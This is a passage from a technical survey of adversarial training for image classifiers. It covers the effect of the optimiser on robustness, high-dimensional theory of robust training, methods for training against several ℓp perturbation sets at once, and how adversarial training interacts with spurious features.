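This protects the network much better against sparse changes than against regular patterns. With the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, changing one of d values by s spreads the change over all frequencies, each with a coefficient of size s/√d. A network with a robust Fourier radius of ε therefore withstands any perturbation with an ℓ1 norm below ε√d. But a wave that changes no value by more than 2ε/√d can have a coefficient of size ε.

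The guarantee does not carry over to real convolutional networks, which are not linear. When Faghri and colleagues ran a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on leading CIFAR-10 defences, accuracy fell almost to zero at a radius of 20/255. But that radius is large, since a perturbation that uses it fully at every frequency has an ℓ2 length of about 4.3, compared with the usual test radius of 0.5. Against an ordinary network, high-frequency attacks succeeded at 8/255, while low-frequency attacks needed about 50/255.

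### When the optimiser and the attack disagree

Adversarial training does not remove the optimiser's influence. If a linear model can withstand the training attack on every example, many weight vectors usually can. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent then tends to the one with the smallest norm, measured in the optimiser's norm, among those with

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖* ≥ 1 for every example i.

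For a suitable λ, this is the same as minimising ‖w‖ + λ‖w‖* while keeping every ordinary margin at least 1. Because λ grows with ε, a larger ε makes the solution depend more on the attack norm and less on the optimiser's norm.

In the noiseless example, gradient descent under ℓ∞ attack gives each feature a weight proportional to θᵢ − ε, or zero if that difference is negative. The table shows how the distance to the boundary depends on the training radius.

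| ℓ∞ training radius | ℓ∞ distance, gradient descent | ℓ∞ distance, coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 0.18 (2/11) | 2 | 2 |

Until the radius is large enough to eliminate the weak features, gradient descent produces a model far less robust than is possible. In general, all optimisers reach the same solution at the largest radius at which a linear model can still withstand every attack on the training set. The choice of optimiser therefore matters most at intermediate radii.

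In practice, models need to be robust on new inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error. Matching the regulariser to the attack is a good default, but they find that the better norm to keep small under ℓ∞ attack depends on the data. When only k of d features determine the label and each input has only k non-zero values, the bounds for small ℓ1 and small ℓ2 norms are similar without an attack. Under attack, the ℓ1 bound gains a term proportional to εk and the ℓ2 bound gains one proportional to ε√(kd). For k = 4 and d = 512, the factors k and √(kd) are 4 and about 45. If all features matter but each input has few non-zero values, however, keeping the ℓ2 norm small gives the better bound even under ℓ∞ attack.

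In simulations, the differences were larger than the bounds predicted. On Gaussian data with 512 features that all mattered, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without attacks. Under ℓ∞ attack with few training examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent.

Neural networks gave less consistent results. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small ReLU networks with one hidden layer to separate the digits 2 and 7. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, accuracy on attacked test images was on average 4.11 points higher with sign descent than with gradient descent, although both reached 100% on attacked training images. In a linear model, sign descent would be the worst of the three optimisers for ℓ∞ robustness. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better than sign descent.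 The optimiser clearly affects robustness in these networks, but the rule for linear models does not predict which optimiser will give the most robust network.

### What more data can remove

With noise, the two classes in the 100-dimensional example overlap. Given enough examples, no boundary separates the classes, and the logistic loss has a single minimum. Coordinate, gradient and sign descent then all converge to weights along θ, and their differences in robustness disappear.

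Even with unlimited data, however, different training objectives can produce different weights. In the same example, training against ℓ∞ attacks still leads to sparse weights, and training against ℓ1 attacks to equal ones. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, identify which part of the loss of accuracy from robust training remains when data are plentiful.

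The inputs are Gaussian, and a fixed "teacher" vector θ₀ determines the labels, possibly with noise. The features come in blocks, each with its own variance, importance to the teacher and exposure to attack. The attacker's perturbation set is an ellipsoid, an ℓ2 ball stretched along some directions, and the set used in training can have a different shape. The number of examples n and the number of features d both go to infinity with a fixed ratio α = n/d.

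In this limit, four quantities determine the errors when the labels have no noise:

- ρ, the variance of the teacher's score;
- q, the variance of the trained model's score;
- m, the covariance of the two scores, so that ϑ = m/√(ρq) is their correlation;
- A, which measures how far an attack of unit strength can move the model's score.

The clean error is arccos(ϑ)/π, so a correlation of ϑ = 0.94 gives an error of 11%. An attack of radius ε can shift the model's score by up to ε√(A/q) standard deviations. The boundary error is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but the attack can push across the decision boundary. The adversarial error is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error.

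If all features belong to one block, √(A/q) is the same for every model. Following the teacher more closely then lowers both clean and adversarial error, so there is no tradeoff between them. Tanner and colleagues prove that the difference between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks in proportion to 1/α, so in this case adversarial training helps or harms noticeably only when data is limited.

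With two blocks, a trade-off can remain. Let s₁ and s₂ be the unweighted parts of the teacher's score from a robust block and a fragile block, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Let the label be the sign of s₁ + 10s₂, so both blocks matter equally. The formulas give these errors for three models under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.05.

| Weights on s₁ and s₂ | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
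| (1, 10), the teacher's own | 0% | 27.8% |
| (1, 4.7), about the best under attack | 11.1% | 21.6% |
| (1, 0) | 25.0% | 27.0% |

No amount of data changes this table. Adversarial training can move the model from the first row towards the second, but this introduces errors on clean inputs. However, the first row is the teacher itself, so the trade-off would disappear if perturbations had to preserve the true label.

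The direction of the attack also matters. Tanner and colleagues find that when an attack acts mainly on directions the teacher does not use, strong enough adversarial training reduces the boundary error to zero without lowering accuracy. Attacks along directions the teacher does use cause a lasting trade-off between boundary error and accuracy, and the training radius then needs tuning.

Giving the fragile block a larger share of a fixed defence than the robust block lowered the boundary error but raised the clean error, so their total could rise or fall. Protecting all features equally worked well, because the same perturbation does more damage to fragile features and training responds to that damage.

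### The best penalty when data are scarce

With few examples, many solutions can fit the data, and the best way to choose among them depends on the attack. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice in a similar high-dimensional limit. It adds a penalty λ(|w₁|ʳ + … + |w_d|ʳ) to the adversarial loss and tunes λ separately for each r. The penalty is ridge when r = 2 and lasso when r = 1. All features have the same variance here, and A is replaced by P, which is the average of |wᵢ| when the attack is in ℓ∞.

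Without an attack, they expect ridge (r = 2) to do best on their Gaussian data. When n = d, the best r moves smoothly from 2 to 1 (lasso) as the ℓ∞ radius grows, so the best penalty at intermediate radii lies between ridge and lasso. Lasso's advantage over ridge is greatest when the attack is strong and n/d is small.

A calculation from their error formula explains why scarce data favour sparse weights. When a model has learned almost nothing, ϑ is near zero and its clean error is near 50%. An ℓ∞ attack changes each value by 0.2/√d. If the weights are random and all non-zero, the attack can shift the score by 0.16 standard deviations, which adds 6.3 points of error. If only one weight in twenty is non-zero, it adds 1.4 points. Sparsity does little harm here because the model is barely aligned with the teacher anyway. A model this poor is useless in either case, but sparsity also reduces the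 attack's effect on models that have learned more and are still weakly aligned. In the simulations of Vilucchio and colleagues, the boundary error vanished as n/d approached zero only for the lasso penalty.

In tests with ellipsoidal attacks, a penalty in the corresponding dual norm gave the lowest adversarial error, and its advantage grew with the attack radius.

### Optimisers in recent work

The learning rate can affect which solution adversarial training reaches. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses linear regression trained on a stream of new examples under ℓ2 attack. Training behaves much like ordinary regression with a ridge penalty whose strength changes over time. If it converges, it reaches a ridge solution whose penalty depends partly on the learning rate. This result covers only ℓ2 attacks, so it does not show whether the learning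 rate can shift robustness from one norm to another.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison across norms in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW and Muon. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, and would be close to sign descent without its running averages. Muon makes the singular values of each layer's update matrix about equal, which limits how much any one direction can dominate. The table gives accuracy under ℓ1 attacks of radius 12 for networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255.

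| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (convolutional) | 8.1% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| WRN-34-10 (convolutional) | 8.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 32.6% | 4.5% | 28.0% |

AdamW gave the least ℓ1 robustness of the three optimisers on WRN-34-10 and only slightly more than SGD on PreActResNet-18, although it should have given the most if the linear rule had carried over. Training ViT-B with AdamW largely failed, with a clean accuracy of 17.9%. None of the three optimisers gave the convolutional networks much ℓ1 robustness.

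Changing the architecture made a much larger difference. With SGD, ViT-B had about four times the ℓ1 accuracy of WRN-34-10, which suggests that ℓ∞ training need not destroy ℓ1 robustness on these images. But ViT-B was less accurate on clean images (64.7% against 80.0%) and under the ℓ∞ attack (31.0% against 44.1%), so the comparison doesn't show whether ViT-B is a better architecture or only makes a different compromise between the two attacks.

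Theoretical work on Adam and Muon has begun to cover non-linear networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses both optimisers as approximate forms of steepest descent, and lists the consequences for adversarial robustness among its open questions.

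## How well can one model be trained against several perturbation sets at once?

Convolutional networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks have little ℓ1 robustness, regardless of the optimiser. If a small CIFAR-10 network is instead trained against several attacks at once, its union accuracy (the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack) is nearly as high as the accuracy that a network trained only against the hardest norm reaches in that norm. The gap is wider for larger networks, and the distances between images do not seem to explain it.

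### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training rules. Both run a separate attack for each perturbation set S₁, …, Sₙ on every training image. If Aₖ(x) is the image that the attack for Sₖ produces, the rules are

max: minimise Σᵢ max over k of L(f(Aₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ),
avg: minimise Σᵢ (1/n) Σₖ L(f(Aₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

If every attack finds the true worst case, the max rule minimises the adversarial loss on the union of the sets, and the avg rule minimises the mean of the separate adversarial losses. These two objectives can rank networks differently. Suppose one network withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 90% of images and ℓ1 attacks on 40%, while another withstands both on the same 60%. The first has the better average accuracy, 65% against 60%, but its union accuracy is at most 40%, against 60% for the second.

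Tramèr and Boneh tried both rules on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 7.8, which are smaller than the usual 8/255 and 12.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If no network does better against an attack than the specialist trained on it, union accuracy can be at most 66.2%. The max-trained network came within about five points of that limit, withstanding both attacks on 61.1% of images. It withstood only the ℓ∞ attack on another 4.6% and only the ℓ1 attack on 1.4%, so on most images it withstood both attacks or neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

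### Gradient masking on MNIST

Joint training did worse on MNIST, supposedly the easier dataset. Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. Models trained against a single norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% in their respective norms, so the ceiling for union accuracy was 71.8%. The max rule reached only 52.4% and the avg rule 49.9%. Gradient masking caused part of the shortfall.

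An ℓ∞-trained MNIST network can threshold its pixel values, as the section on random noise described. Its first layer does this with a few strong filters of the form ReLU(a(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a(x − 0.7)), where x is the value of one pixel and a is a positive constant. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither kind of filter switches on or off. The loss therefore stays smooth over the whole ℓ∞ ball, and gradient-based attacks work properly there.

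An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push single pixels past the threshold. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 10, for example, could switch on the first kind of filter at 33 black pixels. But while a pixel is still black, the filter's output and slope are both zero, so the gradient doesn't show which 33 pixels to change, and a gradient-based attack fails even though successful perturbations exist. An attack that uses only the predicted labels avoids this problem. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Its last column counts an image as correct only if it is still classified correctly under every ℓ2 attack that Tramèr and Boneh ran.

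| MNIST network | Gradient attack | Label-only attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Trained against ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Max rule, three norms | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network withstood the gradient-based ℓ2 attack more often than the network trained on that attack. Thresholding thus gives a lower ℓ2 training loss than real ℓ2 robustness does, and the ℓ2-trained network became robust only because its training ended in a minimum with a higher loss. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training encourages the network to learn thresholding, which then keeps the training attacks from finding its ℓ1 and ℓ2 errors. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several perturbation sets, though both require a lot of computation.

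### One attack for the whole union

The max rule runs each attack from start to finish in its own norm and only then compares the results. Maini and colleagues make the comparison at every step instead, in a method they call multi steepest descent. Starting from the current perturbation δ, each step of the attack does the following:

1. For each norm, it takes the step of fixed size in that norm that raises the loss fastest.
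2. It projects each result back into the ball for that norm.
3. It keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss as the new δ.

A single search can switch norms as it goes and always stays inside the union of the perturbation sets. The candidates share one gradient, so training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, whereas max and avg with three norms take about three times as much.

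On MNIST, at the radii above, Maini and colleagues reached 58.4% union accuracy with multi steepest descent. Their runs of max and avg reached 42.1% and 34.9%, well below what Tramèr and Boneh had obtained from the same rules, which shows how much the results depend on tuning. In Maini and colleagues' search over training settings, max exceeded 40% in a tenth of the runs, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about four-tenths. The network trained with multi steepest descent also had fewer thresholding filters.

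The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10 when Croce and Hein retrained all three methods for their 2022 paper on fine-tuning. With the same architecture and almost identical radii, max did as well as multi steepest descent.

| Method | Union accuracy, Maini and colleagues | Union accuracy, Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Avg | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Max | 34.9% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 47.0% | 43.9% |

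The two groups used different attacks for both training and testing, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But a nine-point rise with the same training rule is larger than most of the gains reported for later methods.

### Two norms that protect a third

All these methods attack in every norm that the model should resist. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows that this is unnecessary for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly under every ℓ1 perturbation δ₁ of size up to ε₁ and every ℓ∞ perturbation δ∞ of size up to ε∞. Its margin under a mixture tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ∞, with t between 0 and 1, is the same weighted average of its margins under δ₁ and δ∞. Both margins are positive, so the average is too. (With more than two classes, the argument applies to the lead of the correct class over each of the others.)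 The classifier is therefore correct throughout the convex hull of the two balls, which is the set of all such mixtures.

The union penalty from the section on combined perturbations shows how large an ℓ2 ball this hull contains. That penalty is at least √(ε₁ε∞)·‖w‖₂, and an ℓ2 attacker with radius r lowers the margin by r‖w‖₂. A linear classifier that withstands the union therefore withstands the ℓ2 attacker whenever r is at most √(ε₁ε∞). Croce and Hein give the exact radius of the largest ℓ2 ball in the hull,

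ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If that ratio is a whole number, the formula reduces to √(ε₁ε∞).

If the classifier is not linear, robustness on both balls guarantees robustness only on their union. A perturbation outside both balls must have an entry above ε∞ in absolute value, and the absolute values of its entries must sum to more than ε₁. Its ℓ2 length is smallest when one entry is ε∞ and the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ is spread evenly over the others, which gives √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)). The difference from the linear case is large at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

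| Region where the classifier is correct | Largest ℓ2 ball inside it |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball, radius 8/255 | 0.031 |
| ℓ1 ball, radius 12 | 0.217 |
| Union of the two | 0.218 |
| Convex hull of the two | 0.614 |

(The 2022 paper gives 0.618 for the last figure, but its own formula gives 0.614.) The usual ℓ2 test radius of 0.5 lies between the last two rows, so a linear classifier that is robust to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations is also robust to ℓ2 perturbations of this size, but an arbitrary classifier may not be. The radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union shrinks as the number of pixels grows, while the radius for the hull depends only on ε₁ and ε∞.

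A ReLU network is linear only within regions of input space, so a robustness guarantee that relies on linearity holds only within the region around the input x. Croce and Hein's 2019 method adds a training penalty that pushes the edges of this region and the decision boundary farther from x, as measured in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. This produced the first networks with proven robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the method works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

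### Fine-tuning on the extreme norms

The 2022 method drops the proof and keeps the shortcut. For each batch of images, Croce and Hein run either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack and never an ℓ2 attack. They choose ℓ1 with probability

e₁ / (e₁ + e∞),

where e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's training errors under the two attacks, so the norm in which the network does worse gets more practice. They call this extreme-norm adversarial training, or E-AT. An epoch takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training, 160 seconds in their test against 466 for the max rule.

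They also found that training from scratch is unnecessary. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained network from the start of this report from 7.7% to 42.2%. Three epochs with the max rule gave the same union accuracy. E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy was slightly higher, at 68.1% against 67.0%, although only the max rule trained on ℓ2 attacks. On a much larger network trained with 500,000 extra images, three epochs raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch produced the first networks with any measured robustness to all three norms.

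To test whether the hull protects these networks, Croce and Hein fine-tuned one network with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 in ℓ∞ with 6 in ℓ1 to 4/255 with 24, keeping √(ε₁ε∞) constant. If only the union were safe, the protected ℓ2 radius would have varied from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured ℓ2 accuracy curves were nearly identical, as expected if the whole hull is safe.

Jiang and Singh's later paper, *RAMP* (2024), allows another check because it uses training radii for which the hull is too small. The table compares networks trained from scratch, with an ℓ1 radius of 12 throughout. The first row uses Croce and Hein's own figures for max.

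| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ2 radius in hull | ℓ2 accuracy, E-AT | ℓ2 accuracy, max | Union, E-AT | Union, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 67.5% | 66.0% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 25.5% | 35.7% | 25.5% | 35.6% |
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 64.1% | 63.6% | 55.4% | 56.4% |

In the second row, the ℓ2 ball extends far beyond the hull, and leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training lowered ℓ2 accuracy by ten points. In the third row, the ball also extends beyond the hull, but ℓ2 accuracy did not fall. The hull gives a radius at which a linear model is guaranteed to be robust, but a network can be robust beyond that radius.

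### Keeping the robustness a network already has

Fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 attacks destroys much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch. Jiang and Singh designed RAMP to slow this loss. They first pick the two perturbation sets with the largest volume, which at the usual radii are the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls. For each batch they attack every image in both norms and select the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. On these images they penalise the difference between the class probabilities under the two attacks, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The full loss is

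L_max + λ·L_KL,

where L_max is the max rule's loss on the two norms. The second term pulls the network's answers under ℓ1 attack towards the correct answers it already gives under ℓ∞ attack.

When training from scratch, RAMP also includes a step meant to recover clean accuracy. In each epoch, it trains two copies of the network from the same weights, one on clean images and one on attacked images. For each layer, it then computes the cosine similarity between the two weight changes. If the similarity is positive, it multiplies the clean change by that value; otherwise it sets the clean change to zero. Finally, it adds half of the resulting clean change and half of the attacked change to the starting weights.

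RAMP improved only slightly on the max rule where Jiang and Singh compared the two. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy and max reached 44.0%, each with a standard deviation of more than half a point over five runs. In fine-tuning at the two unusual sets of radii in the table above, RAMP's lead was 0.1 and 0.3 points. For larger networks, they compared RAMP only with E-AT. RAMP raised union accuracy from 51.6% to 53.3% on the largest CIFAR-10 network and from 23.4% to 29.1% on an ImageNet transformer. Since RAMP's loss includes the max loss, the max rule alone might have produced much of this gain. The ImageNet gain is also less certain because Croce and Hein had measured 26.7% for the same transformer after E-AT, rather than 23.4%. For a ResNet-50, they measured 21.7% after E-AT, which is higher than RAMP's 20.9%.

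### Guarantees for more than one norm

Gradient masking cannot produce a false proof of robustness. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, train networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. The verifier surrounds an image with a box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit can take. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation in the box can change the label.

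Boxes suit ℓ∞ perturbations, but the bounds they give get looser with each layer. The training method therefore finds an adversarial example within a slightly smaller ball and propagates only a small box around that example. Jiang and colleagues do this for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They combine the two losses by taking a weighted sum, by taking the larger, or by using each norm for half of each batch. They also add a penalty, like RAMP's, that makes the two sets of bounds similar on images already certified as robust.

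Networks certified for one norm tend to have little certified accuracy for another. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, the ℓ∞-certified network had a certified ℓ2 accuracy of 6.0%, and the ℓ2-certified network had a certified ℓ∞ accuracy of 0%. Certified accuracy can be this low because the bounds are too loose to prove robustness, so it is weaker evidence of conflict than a successful attack. Jiang and colleagues report improvements of up to 25.8% in certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier certified training.

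Their analysis also helps interpret other people's results. For two perturbation sets, union error is the error on the harder set plus an "alignment error", the share of images that the network classifies correctly under the harder set but not under the easier one. If the two sets conflict, the network may resist them on different images, or it may resist the harder set less often than a network trained against that set alone.

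### Adding perturbation sets over time

A defender may learn of a new attack only after training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) trains a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tunes it as three more are introduced: a spatial attack that displaces pixels slightly, an ℓ∞ attack, and an attack that changes colours.

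Their theory concerns the network's logits, the scores it computes for the classes before turning them into probabilities. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that two attacks can move the logits of image x, in Euclidean distance, and suppose the loss changes by at most M for each unit the logits move. If the network has a higher loss under attack 1, then

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · average of (d₁(x) + d₂(x)) + D,

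where D allows for estimating the average from a finite sample. This suggests penalising the distance directly. Dai and colleagues add λ times the average of d(x) to the training loss, computed for whichever attack they are training on.

| Training on ℓ2 attacks | Clean | ℓ2, 0.5 | Spatial | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Colour | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
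| With the penalty, λ = 1 | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |

The network became far more robust to a spatial attack that was not used in training, and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. The bound does not really explain this. An attacker who may leave the image unchanged can always achieve at least the clean loss, so d₂ can drop out and the gap is at most M times the average of d₁ plus the sampling term. Here attack 1 is the spatial attack, but training penalised only the distance for ℓ2. The spatial distance shrank too, but that is an empirical finding. It also seems sensitive to the penalty's strength, since spatial accuracy was only 17.4% with λ = 0.5. These spatial figures come from a gradient attack with 20 steps, so a stronger attack could lower them.

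The penalty also slowed forgetting. Fine-tuning on the spatial attack alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. The next table compares networks after all four attacks have been introduced. "Sampled attacks" means training on one attack per batch, chosen by Croce and Hein's rule. The hours include the initial training.

| Method | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
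|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule on all four, from scratch | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| Max rule, fine-tuned at each arrival | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Sampled attacks, fine-tuned at each arrival | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

The older max rule still gives the best union accuracy, and fine-tuning with it takes no longer in total than fine-tuning with the regularisation penalty. The penalty is a better choice for clean and average accuracy, and for the period before a new attack is known. On two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all four attacks did better than fine-tuning.

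### How many examples and attacks learning requires

A union of perturbation sets is itself a perturbation set, so in principle a learner needs no special theory for it. Suppose the learner chooses among N classifiers using n training images. On each image, a classifier either survives every allowed perturbation or does not, so its union error on the training set is an average of n zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the training and true union errors of all N classifiers differ by at most

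√( ln(2N/ρ) / (2n) ).

With a million classifiers, 50,000 images and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points. It does not depend on the number or shape of the perturbation sets, but the learner must be able to find the worst perturbation for every image. The bound is also useless for a neural network. If a network has a million weights of 32 bits each, ln N is about 22 million and the formula gives a difference of about 15, although errors cannot differ by more than 1. Infinite classes can be even harder, since some problems require arbitrarily many examples for worst-case robustness (see the section on random noise).

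A learner can even cope with perturbation sets it does not know, if an attacker shows it every successful attack and one of the N classifiers withstands all of them. The learner labels each input by a majority vote of the remaining classifiers. Whenever the attacker finds a perturbed image on which the vote is wrong, the learner discards every classifier that voted wrongly, which is at least half of them. The fully robust classifier always stays, so the attacker can succeed at most log₂N times. This limit is 19 for a million classifiers and 32 million for the network with a million weights, where there are too many classifiers to compute the vote.

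This result depends mainly on the assumption that a fully robust classifier exists. That assumption fails at the radii in Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility theorem, where no classifier does better than guessing against the union of the perturbation sets.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

As noted earlier, the distances between CIFAR-10 images do not obviously force any gap. The next table compares specialists' accuracy under ℓ∞, the hardest of the three norms here, with RAMP's results on the same architectures. The specialists' figures come from Croce and Hein, who tested the two larger networks on 1,000 images. Both of those networks were trained with extra images.

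| Network | ℓ∞, specialist | ℓ∞, RAMP | Union, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 48.1% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned | 62.9% | 55.9% | 52.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 54.7% | 53.3% |

The alignment error, the difference between the last two columns, is 1.4 to 3 points. For the two larger networks, most of the gap is ℓ∞ robustness that the multi-norm network lost relative to the specialist. Brief fine-tuning may explain some of it, since Croce and Hein found that union accuracy kept rising with more epochs.

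Limited capacity looks like a minor cause. The third network is more than twice as deep as the second and 1.6 times as wide, but its union accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, while its specialist accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Data matter more. After E-AT, a WideResNet-34-20 without extra images reached 46.2%, and the smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 extra images reached 50.1%, although the two also differed in how they were first trained. Tramèr and Boneh's max and avg networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set but about 60% union accuracy on test images, so they had the capacity to fit the training data but lacked features that generalized.

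Weak attacks have caused problems in both training and testing. Training on a weak ℓ1 attack gives a network very little ℓ1 robustness. Maini and colleagues' ℓ1-trained network scored 7.9% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 12, while Croce and Hein's, which trained on a better attack, scored 59.5%. A weak attack in testing makes a network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines many attacks and compares the result with AutoAttack, the standard suite. With 12,000 queries per image, its ℓ1 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences it tested. Published union accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high, but so may the specialists' figures, and the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than reported.

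Part of the gap may come from not knowing which attack to expect. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) studies this for a single norm. It gives one network the ℓ∞ radius as an extra input that rescales the network's internal features, which adds 4.6% to its parameters. On CIFAR-10, this network matched or slightly beat separate ResNet-18 networks trained for radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, but lost 1.2 points on clean images. A network trained on the same range of radii without the radius as an input lost 7.5 points on clean images and 3.9 at 8/255. The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where a larger network using it had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, against the specialist's 39.6%. A defender against a union of norms can't supply the norm as an input in the same way, because the attacker chooses it after seeing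 the image.

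## Does adversarial training make a model rely on features that fail under a shift?

So far, the features that predicted the label in training still predicted it in testing, unless an attack changed them. In practice, the relation between features and labels can also change. Most photographs of ships show water, so a network can learn to recognise water as well as hulls. The hull is a core feature because it determines the label, while water is a spurious feature because it only correlates with the label in the training data. A network that relies on water will do badly on ships in dry dock. Adversarial training can increase this reliance, because a second predictive feature makes a model harder to attack even if the feature is spurious.

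### A regression model with core and spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies linear regression on Gaussian inputs X with mean zero and covariance Σ. The target is Y = X·θ° + W, where W is noise with variance σ_w² and θ° has non-zero weights only on core features. The spurious features predict Y because they correlate with the core ones, but they add no information about Y once the core features are known. With unlimited data and no attack, least squares therefore recovers θ° and gives every spurious feature zero weight.

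By the dual-norm formula, an ℓp attack of radius ε turns a squared error r² into (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. Here r = Y − X·θ is normal with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ°)ᵀΣ(θ − θ°) + σ_w². The average absolute value of such a variable is c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Expanding the attacked error, averaging over r and completing the square gives

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², where c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36.

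This loss is convex in θ, so every local minimum is global. It also rises with both σ and ‖θ‖_q, so the best weights have the smallest ordinary error of all weights with the same norm. The solutions are therefore those of ridge regression under ℓ2 attack and lasso under ℓ∞ attack. If the targets contain noise, shrinking the weights somewhat lowers the loss even under a weak attack. The model then loses part of the signal from the core features, and spurious features can replace some of it.

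### Why the attack norm matters

Suppose there is one core feature with standard deviation 1 and true weight 1, and one spurious feature with standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the core feature. Lowering the core weight to 1 − h leaves an error of h times the core feature, which a positive spurious weight can partly correct. The penalty that adversarial training puts on that spurious weight depends on the attack.

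- Under ℓ1 attack, the penalty depends on the largest weight, so the spurious weight costs nothing until it exceeds the core weight.
- Under ℓ2 attack, a small spurious weight b next to a core weight a raises the norm by only about b²/(2a). The first small amount is almost free, so the model always uses some.
- Under ℓ∞ attack, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights. The spurious feature is worth using only if it corrects more error per unit of weight than the core feature, which requires ρs > 1.

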